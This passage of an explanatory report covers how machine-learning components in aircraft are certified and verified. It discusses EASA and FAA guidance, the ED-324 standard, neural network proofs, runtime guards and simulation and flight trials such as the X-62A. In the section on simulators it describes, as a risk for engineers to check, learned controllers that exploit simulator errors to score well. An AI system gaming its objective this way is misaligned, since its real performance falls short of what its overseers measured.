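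Developers verify that network on independent data, reporting its errors and its response to noise and unusual inputs. They also have to give a numerical bound on how much worse it could perform on new images, which is a problem for camera systems because MLEAP found such bounds inconclusive for deep networks. EASA expects engineers to be able to explain the results. For example, a map of the most influential pixels might show that the network locates the runway's corners from approach lights, which some runways lack.

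The developers then convert the network for the aircraft. The training computer may store each weight as a 32-bit number and the onboard processor as a 16-bit integer, and the rounding can move the corners. A shift of half a pixel would use up a quarter of a two-pixel tolerance. They document each change, show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour, and verify the converted version on the onboard processor. This produces a second set of test results and a comparison with the first.

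Finally, engineers connect the component to the camera, the satellite receiver and the displays, and test the system and the aircraft against the original requirements. The integration records include those results and any unresolved faults. EASA also wants the system to record data in flight to help monitor its safety and investigate accidents.

A reviewer can use these records to catch a careless project, but not to establish that careful work was enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the methods or tools for meeting them. Two applicants could therefore complete every record with very different amounts of supporting evidence.

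### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA also classifies systems by the role that people keep. The runway examples here are illustrations.

| AI level | Division of work | Runway version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded approach images after the flight |
| 1 | The system informs or advises; a person decides and acts | Draws a box around the runway on a display |
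| 2 | The system can choose and carry out actions; a person oversees them and can override | Steers the approach while the pilots watch |
| 3A | The system decides and acts; a person monitors remotely | Lands a cargo drone watched from the ground |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without a person | Lands a drone that nobody is watching |

These AI levels are easy to confuse with assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure could be. A system that adjusts the cabin lighting by itself could be AI level 3B and assurance level E. A display that shows the aircraft's position to a pilot flying in fog is only AI level 1, but it needs assurance level B because an undetected error could be hazardous.

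For now, the assurance level is the tighter constraint. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only if nothing inside the AI constituent needs level A or B, and unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data) only at level D. It set these limits because it has little operating experience with its guidance and some of the hardest objectives have no accepted methods yet. It also says applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items within the constituent.

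A runway network that steers the autopilot in fog would therefore be excluded. The same network might qualify as an aid in clear weather, when the pilots can see the runway, if safety engineers rate its worst failure as no more severe than major.

### Where the European rules stand

The concept papers that contain this guidance are not binding. EASA applies them to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. The UK CAA has also consulted on a special condition, and its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

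EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) adds that EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which would also provide some of the missing experience.

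The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, including aerodromes.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic) and AI level 3. Developers of self-landing drones therefore have draft guidance, but the first proposed regulation doesn't cover them.

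### The joint industry standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the detail. For learned components, that standard will be ED-324/ARP6983, if the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE finishes it. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve. EUROCAE lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December 2026, and the target publication date is 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases aren't due until mid-2027.

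The committee and EASA share the main ideas, including learning assurance, the W-shaped process and the constituent, but they differ in scope. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security and human factors, which EASA includes along with ethics. This issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, and developers can't use it if their hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The committee leaves the existing aviation standards unchanged, so developers would still follow ARP4754B for the system and DO-178C for the code.

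The committee's 2025 presentation describes a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. Together, these mean a network can count as correct while making errors, as long as it makes few enough. Setting the threshold is therefore one of the most important safety decisions in the project, and keeping good records later can't make up for a bad threshold.

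### The American approach

EASA began with general guidance, whereas the FAA is learning from individual applications. When a project raises a new question, the applicant and the FAA record their agreed answer in an issue paper. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA uses existing procedures unless they are clearly inadequate, and starts with frozen networks in low-risk functions. It sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. It also warns against describing AI as though it were a person, because designers and developers must remain accountable.

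Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about ED-324's emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the network itself and show that the deployed version meets them. Applicants would have to measure how closely the network's outputs match the data, its expected error and their confidence in that figure, and how much a small change in the input alters the output. They would also have to describe the network's behaviour inside and outside its domain, and show that the data cover all valid inputs.

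The FAA's concern is reasonable. Two training runs with equally good records can produce networks that behave differently, and only one of those networks will be installed in the aircraft. But test samples are too small to demonstrate very low failure rates, and a certifier needs process records to establish that the samples were fair. Process records and test results are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

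EASA, by contrast, wants ED-324 to be ready in time to support its own rulemaking and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. Manufacturers want both authorities to accept one method, as they do for conventional software, so that nobody has to certify the same component twice.

### The car standard

The car industry already has ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in vehicle electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 covers, for example, a network that overlooks a pedestrian although nothing is broken. As in aviation, developers work through requirements, data, verification and monitoring in use, but they bring the evidence together in an explicit safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 has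 no equivalent of aviation's temporary bar on the two highest levels, so carmakers can apply it to functions such as emergency braking. It is a preliminary specification, not a full international standard, and following it is not in itself government approval.

### A cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace chose a very cautious first case to bring to the FAA. Its system recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, who can ignore it, so it has to meet only level D. A small neural network replaces an existing algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operational domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that explained how this evidence could show compliance.

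Bezzecchi and colleagues (one of whom works for Collins) consider this proof that existing procedures can handle a learned component. It shows this only for level D, and two features made the case easier. A bad recommendation has little effect on safety. Collins could also presumably run the old algorithm to get a reference answer for any input, whereas nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct runway corners for every possible image.

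### The helicopter weight estimator

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) applied the second half of the W to a more demanding component, which they assumed would need level C. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators add up cautious weight estimates for the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, used a network trained on data from Airbus's fleet. It estimates the weight at take-off from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for about 12 seconds.

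They had no formula for the correct weight, so they wrote statistical requirements.

| Measure | Required on the test set | Result | Bound at 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% | Below 2% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain | Above 80% | 84.9% | Above 82.8% |

They also checked whether they had enough test samples. To be 99 per cent confident that the average error was within 5 per cent of the measured value, they needed 1,811 samples, and they had 2,110. This calculation treats the samples as independent. Suppose instead that they came from 211 helicopters with ten take-offs each, and that errors on the same helicopter had a correlation of just 0.02. The effective sample size would be

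$$\frac{2{,}110}{1 + 9 \times 0.02} \approx 1{,}790$$

which is slightly too few.

A bigger weakness is that both requirements concern overall performance. If one estimate in a thousand were wrong by 30 per cent of the maximum weight, those errors would add only 0.03 percentage points to the average error, and the network could still pass. Such errors may not matter much for scheduling maintenance, one of the two proposed uses, but a single one could matter a great deal in the other, a system that warns crews about terrain. Level C would also call for a requirement on rare large errors.

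The evidence for the conversion to aircraft hardware was more convincing. Valot and colleagues required the onboard network to match the trained network's outputs bit for bit, so that the original accuracy results would still apply. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format, and eight matched on the test set. The ninth used an instruction that combines multiplication and addition and rounds the result differently. With that instruction switched off, the outputs matched on the same processor and compiler.

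They also stored the weights separately from the code, so developers can retrain the network without changing the program. The retrained weights would need new accuracy tests, but the programmers wouldn't have to repeat their work on the code.

The project exposed two gaps in the draft rules. Valot and colleagues found it unclear how the network's requirements should connect to the software requirements in DO-178C, and treated them as the same. Their design also uses unsupervised learning in a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. ED-324 doesn't cover unsupervised learning, and EASA would initially accept it only at level D, one level below the estimator that the monitor is supposed to protect.

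### The runway-sign reader

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues designed a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. They first argued that it could meet the objectives for level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they aimed for level C with two redundant networks of different designs. Conventional system standards allow two independent level D items to support a level C function.

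EASA's position on reducing levels inside an AI constituent appears to rule that out. If so, each network would have to meet level C separately. The argument also depends on the two networks making different mistakes, but both might misread the same faded sign. The project usefully demonstrates how to assemble the evidence, but the researchers had not obtained approval for an aircraft.

### Rules without a service record

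Regulators trust conventional development assurance largely because aircraft developed under it have flown safely for decades. Learning assurance copies its structure but has neither a comparable safety record nor traceable code. Complete documentation from the W-shaped process could therefore be much weaker evidence than an equally complete DO-178C file.

Regulators and the standards committee largely accept this, and they are limiting the possible damage while they learn. EASA says it will reconsider its restrictions after it gains experience. The committee describes its cap at level C as protection against "novelty uncertainties", and the FAA prefers to start with advisory functions at level D. Conventional flight software also once had to enter service without a long record, although its reviewers could at least inspect the code.

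This plan should work fairly well at the lower levels. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 300,000 hours in about five weeks. If they have no major failures in that time, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the level C limit of one per 100,000 hours. The same fleet would need ten years to support the level B limit, and could not support the level A limit in any practical length of time.

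Those hours count only if people notice the failures and report them. A pilot who ignores a poor altitude suggestion may never mention it. Good results from the cruise-level adviser would also be weak evidence about a camera network trained on different data, so regulators would need to follow many different components before they could credit the process that produced them. Experience could eventually justify allowing some learned components at level B. For level A, developers would need either a different kind of evidence about the network or a design in which its failure can't cause a catastrophe.

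## Evidence from mathematical proof: of the network, or of a guard around it

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no test can do. Engineers can either prove properties of the trained network itself or leave the network unproved and surround it with a simple mechanism they can verify, so that a wrong output does no harm.

To prove a property of a network $f$, an engineer chooses a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, then shows that

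$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For a network that helps drones avoid collisions, $X$ might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and $Y$ might contain every output that orders a turn. A single input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$ is a counterexample and disproves the property.

The value of a proof depends on the choice of $X$ and $Y$. For example, it is easy to prove that the runway network described earlier always places the runway's corners inside the picture, but that gives a certifier no reason to believe that the corners are in the right places.

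### A proof for two neurons

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network that a reader can check by hand. It has one input, $x$, and two neurons. One neuron multiplies the input by 1 and the other by −1, and both replace a negative result with zero. The output is their sum:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of possible values one step of the network at a time. Neurons $a$ and $b$ are each between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 2. The proof fails even though the requirement is true, since $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method treats $a$ and $b$ as unrelated, when $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at the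 same time.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $b$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $a$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

But each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could require $2^{300}$ cases, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so verification tools split a neuron into cases only when necessary. If $x$ ran from 0.2 to 1 in the example, $a$ would always be on and $b$ always off, so neither would need splitting.

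Tools also use tighter bounds than intervals. Between −1 and 1, the straight line $(x+1)/2$ never falls below $a$, and the line $(1-x)/2$ never falls below $b$. Adding them gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ cancels, which leaves the exact answer without any splitting. In a deeper network, the lines usually leave some slack at each layer, so the leading tools use lines first and then split the neurons that add the most slack.

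### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that MLEAP studied, has been the standard test case for these methods. Its table of correct advice takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics. Developers of an early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

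Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues applied to these networks, extends a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. It starts with trial values that may violate the rules for some neurons, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs to that neuron. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

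The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, for all 42 networks they tried. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. They also ran out of time on a property about strong turns, and found a counterexample to one about what should follow a weak left turn.

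In the most instructive result, 35 networks broke the researchers' requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are designed to avoid changing an instruction they have just given. The attempted proof therefore exposed a bad requirement, which is a validation problem, and the networks did not need to change.

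### What the tools could prove in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools that the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds per case for many of the cases.

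The table gives its results on six of the competition's problem sets.

| Network | Input values | Adjustable parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with an image generator | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, which classifies photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
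| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers with mostly two-valued weights | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool resolved every case for a network with 138 million parameters, partly because some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change. It did not resolve more than a third of the cases for transformers about two thousand times smaller, whose arithmetic is harder to bound with linear functions.

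The networks for aircraft parts come from Collins Aerospace and estimate how long a component will last. They suit this kind of proof because engineers can write sensible requirements for them. For example, if the sensor readings lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in a given range.

A certifier who accepts a proof must also trust the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool did this 955 times, partly because of a late bug, and the winner did it once. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner proved 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the test was unlikely to expose a false one because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors,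 and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the tool.

Rounding is a further difficulty, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but a computer rounds at every step. The competition used to accept counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so the same property could in principle count as both proved and disproved. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but concede that borderline results can still depend on the software that runs the network. For an aircraft, engineers would have to prove the property with some margin or analyse the rounding on the onboard processor.

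### Correct instructions and avoided collisions

The ACAS Xu properties concern single outputs, but a collision depends on a series of them. The system issues a new instruction every second, the aircraft turns, and the next instruction depends on where it has gone. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checked this complete loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

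They worked backward from the collisions. They took all the situations in which two aircraft at the same altitude are within 500 feet of each other and divided them into about 1.3 million small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether a network would have given the instruction needed to bring them from there into that group. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were far enough apart for the encounter to begin. To keep the number of checks finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

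The method usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions recurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind when the system turned the drone back into that path.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the researchers found about one collision per 21 million simulated encounters, and none at the extreme speeds where the backward search had found them.

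One version was proved safe, but it rounds its inputs and requires the drone to fly at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots), which few drones do. The networks were an early prototype, so these collisions are not evidence about the ACAS Xu standard that regulators later received. But the prototype had passed most of the Reluplex checks, and a certifier who relied on them would have approved a system that can steer into another aircraft.

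### Safety nets

When developers have a complete table of correct answers, they can avoid most of this difficulty by storing the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one that gives turning instructions and one that tells pilots to climb or descend. They trained networks on the tables, ran them on every entry, and recorded each wrong answer in a small correction table. In use, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

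| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Together, the network and the correction table reproduce every entry in the original table. A worse network makes the correction table larger but doesn't make the combined system less accurate. Christensen and colleagues argue that this design meets several of EASA's hardest objectives for machine learning, including the numerical bound on performance with new inputs that MLEAP could not obtain for deep networks.

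The guarantee holds only at the table's entries, but in flight the system rounds each situation to the nearest entry. The turning system has 41 values for each angle, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. With that spacing, rounding could shift the other aircraft sideways by about 4,400 feet at the system's maximum range of 56,000 feet. An earlier safety net, from 2021, avoided this problem because its developers used verification tools to check whole regions between entries, though only for one pair of speeds.

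It is also doubtful whether these two systems need networks at all. The safety net stores only the best instruction for each entry, and a plain list of those instructions, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the systems' sizes with the 4 gigabytes that a full ACAS X table would require. They estimate that tighter storage would cut the climbing system to about 20 MiB, but a plain list would need only 17 MiB at half a byte per entry. Networks may save more space on the full-size tables, which could have over a billion entries for each part of the turning system, but nobody has yet shown that a safety net of that size would fit on an aircraft.

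### Why small image changes are not enough

A runway network has no table of correct answers, so its developers would need a proof about images. Most image properties in the competition, like those MLEAP checked on crater images, concern stability. The network's answer for a given photograph must stay the same when any of the pixels change by up to a small amount. For the vision transformers, the permitted change was one step on a 256-level brightness scale.

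Such a proof shows that no attack of that size on that photograph can change the network's answer, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the network marks a taxiway as the runway, the proof may only confirm that it will make the same mistake under every such attack.

The proof also does not cover the next photograph, because when a white runway edge shifts by one pixel against dark grass, some pixels can change by a hundred brightness steps. One of the competition's problem sets is meant to describe changes more realistically, by moving the camera. The movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels in about a seventh of a microsecond. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases.

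Even for small changes, the results fall far short of what aviation requires. The competition included networks trained to make proofs easier. One of them correctly classified 83.5 per cent of a set of tiny photographs. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and would not change if each pixel changed by up to two steps. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

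To prove that the network always finds the runway, engineers would have to define $X$ as every image that shows a runway within the operational domain. For ACAS Xu, a comparable set is easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. LARD 2.0 also has numerical limits on distance and angle, but they describe the aircraft's position. No formula converts them into the pixels a camera would record at every runway, in every season, and with slight dirt on the lens. If engineers had a rule that separated runway images from all others, they could use it to find the runway and wouldn't need a learned component.

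Researchers have found a partial way around this. The taxiing controller in the table steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its developers trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network takes these four quantities as inputs, and an engineer can set limits on them. Nine tools settled all 60 cases.

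The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never draws standing water or tyre marks, the proof doesn't cover images that contain them. Developers have to compare generated images with real ones to find such gaps. That comparison again relies on sampling, so the same limits on sample size apply.

### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard avoids the need to prove anything about the network. It has a monitor that measures how close the aircraft is to a safety limit, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified by conventional means, and a rule for switching from the complex controller to the backup.

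The switching rule makes the proof possible. Let $R$ be the set of situations from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. At each check, the guard leaves the controller in charge only if the aircraft will still be in $R$ at the next check, whatever the controller does in the meantime. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. An aircraft that starts in $R$ stays safe because any switch to the backup happens while the aircraft is still in $R$.

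That argument holds however the controller works, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. It still depends on accurate measurements, a realistic model of how the aircraft moves, and a backup that works when needed. The guard must also act early enough. An aircraft that sinks another 15 metres after the backup orders a climb will hit the ground if the guard waits until the aircraft is only 10 metres up.

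ASTM International published a standard for this design, F3269, in 2017. It first covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft more generally. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so developers need strong evidence for those parts but can accept weaker evidence for the complex function.

A conventional guard could be a way around the current European limits. Under ARP4754B's rule for two independent items, engineers could build the guard to level A and, in principle, use a network at level C in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The authority would first have to agree that the guard and the network are independent.

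### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known guard in service keeps F-16 fighters from crashing into the ground if their pilots lose consciousness, as can happen in a tight turn. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it recovered immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

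A rough calculation shows how long it can wait. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. If rolling upright takes one second, and gravity cancels about a fifth of the pull, the height it needs is

$$125 + \frac{250^2}{39}\,(1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 340 \text{ metres}$$

The aircraft would hit the ground 2.7 seconds after passing that height. With some margin added, the guard acts later than almost any conscious pilot would, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. Its designers put avoiding interference ahead of preventing every crash, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control unnecessarily. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

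The guard works the same way whether the pilot has fainted or a network has put the aircraft into a dive. Engineers flying learned software on the X-62A, a modified F-16, also keep safety limits outside the networks. But the guard can't supervise a landing, because the aircraft is supposed to reach the ground. A guard for the runway network needs the runway's location. It could compare the camera's position estimate with one from satellite navigation and the stored runway coordinates, and command a climb if they don't match.

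### How much a guard improves the odds

Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one such error in 10,000. If the guard is no more likely to fail when the network is wrong, the rate of undetected errors is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

This is one in ten million hours, which just meets the limit for a hazardous failure. To meet the limit for a catastrophic failure, the guard could miss no more than one error in a million.

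Testers can check the network's share fairly easily, since 3,000 hours without an error would support it at 95 per cent confidence. The guard's share is harder to check because, by the same formula, the guard would have to catch about 30,000 errors in a row. Waiting for the network to make that many errors would take 30 million flight hours, as many as testers would need to demonstrate the combined rate directly. The guard reduces the testing needed only if engineers can verify it by other means or testers can create realistic errors in a simulator.

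The multiplication also fails if the guard and the network share a sensor. Suppose the guard checks the runway position with a simple edge-finding program that uses the same camera. Low sun or dirt on the lens could then mislead both. If a fraction $s$ of the network's errors have a cause that also defeats the guard, the guard's miss rate becomes

$$s + (1 - s) \times 10^{-4}$$

| Errors with a shared cause | Guard misses | Undetected errors |
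|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 per 5 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 | 1 per 99,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 per 10,000 hours |

If only one error in a hundred has a shared cause, the system is about a hundred times worse than if none did. Improving the edge-finding program would then hardly help. As with the two landing channels that shared a database, the designers would do better to give the guard a different source of information.

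### Functions that a guard cannot protect

A guard needs an independent way to detect the error and a safe action to take afterward. Many functions lack one or the other.

| Function | Independent check | Safe backup |
|---|---|---|
| Flying near mountains | Terrain map and position | Pull up |
| Landing with satellite navigation | Compare the two positions | Climb away |
| Landing in fog without satellite navigation | Little, unless the airport has a radio beam | Climb away, if there is enough fuel |
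| Avoiding another aircraft | A second sensor that tracks it | None that always works |
| Choosing a missile's target | None that is simple | Steer into empty ground, if there is time |

Collision avoidance has no backup that is always safe, because turning, climbing and holding course can each cause a collision in some encounters. An aerodynamically unstable fighter would break up or go out of control within seconds if its stabilising control system stopped, so the backup has to be a complete flight controller. An engineless glider close to the ground can't climb away from a bad approach.

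Vision systems usually lack an independent check. An airline gains most from a runway camera when satellite navigation is jammed or the airport has no radio beam, but in those cases the guard has little to compare the camera with. A radio altimeter would still show that the aircraft is too low, but not that it is lined up with the wrong parallel runway.

The missile is an even harder case. A simple guard can keep it inside a permitted area and make it abort after a set time, and engineers can verify both limits without knowing anything about the network. But within that area, the guard would have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, and the Army would be using a network because nobody could write a simple rule for that.

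## Evidence from simulation and live trials of AI-controlled vehicles

No simple check can catch a missile's neural network mistaking a tractor for a tank, so testers have to run the system to look for such errors. They usually start in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, and make each later stage more realistic.

| Stage | What is real | What testers can find |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The software | Bad decisions across a very large number of situations |
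| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Decisions that arrive too late |
| Simulation with operators | The computer and the people | Confusing displays and misplaced trust |
| Flight against simulated targets | The aircraft and its crew or operators | Errors in the model of the aircraft |
| Flight on a closed range | Everything, but testers plan the events | Faults in sensors and in links between parts |
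| Realistic use | Everything, with ordinary troops | Failure to do the mission |

These stages roughly follow the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which the Department of Defense published in September 2025 for government test teams. Its guidance is not mandatory, and it doesn't cover software that only advises people.

The guidebook mainly argues that no single method is enough. Fast simulation can cover trillions of scenarios, but only by simplifying them, while the most realistic trials are too expensive to repeat often. It therefore recommends a cycle in which testers first run a large batch of simulations on one component, such as a target detector and its camera. They set aside the conditions in which it always fails or easily succeeds, and try some of the rest in more realistic tests. If the results differ from the simulations, engineers correct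 the model and rerun the batch. Then they add more components and repeat the process.

### Validating a simulator

To validate a simulator, engineers check that it represents reality accurately enough for a particular use. They can recreate a real flight in the simulator and compare the two. The Department of Defense wants them to compare the spread of results as well as the averages.

Suppose a drone misses its waypoints by 50 metres on average, both in simulation and in flight, and a miss of more than 80 metres is dangerous. If the simulated misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a dangerous miss happens about once in a billion attempts. If the real standard deviation is 20 metres, it happens about once in 15 attempts.

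Training a controller by trial and error in a simulator favours any manoeuvre that scores well, including those that score well only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulator underestimates drag in steep turns, for example, the controller will learn to make too many steep turns.

This can happen even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 1,000 possible manoeuvres would each gain an aircraft 100 metres on its opponent, and the simulator's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Training picks the manoeuvre with the highest prediction, typically about 132 metres, but in flight the aircraft gains only 100. Engineers who checked the simulator against manoeuvres chosen by human pilots might find no bias, so they also need to check it against the manoeuvres the trained controller selects.

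One remedy is to vary the simulator's drag, sensor noise and other settings at random, so that the controller can't rely on one particular error. Testers can also run the finished software in a separate simulator owned by the government. The controller has had no chance to adapt to that simulator's errors, although the two simulators may share some errors.

A simulator may also leave out something important. In August 2020, a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it made close head-on attacks that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that research on reinforcement learning for longer-range air combat still deals mostly with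 one-against-one fights. Agents trained that way get no practice working with other aircraft.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA next tried learned agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test flight-control software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their agents onto the aircraft in early December 2022 and made several flights over several days.

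The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 5,000 per flight. Rapid changes help development, but they make it harder to combine the flights as evidence, because the software flown in September was very different from the software flown in December.

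In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. MeriTalk reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds.

AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that safety pilots on board could take over from the AI agents but never had to. A pilot would have had little chance of correcting a last-second mistake, so safety must also have depended on the gradual build-up and on limits outside the learned software.

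Engineers tested one such set of limits on the X-62A in September 2024, this time with a human pilot flying. As the aircraft neared a limit, the software gradually blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot tried to break the limits.

The Air Force did not disclose who won the 2023 dogfights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A flew only air-to-air missions, without real-world sensors, jamming or uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested how well the agents could fly and manoeuvre, but not whether they could find an enemy who was trying to hide.

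### Choosing which conditions to try

The Department of Defense says that weather, terrain, other traffic and enemy actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Its regulations require testers to use statistical methods to choose which combinations to test.

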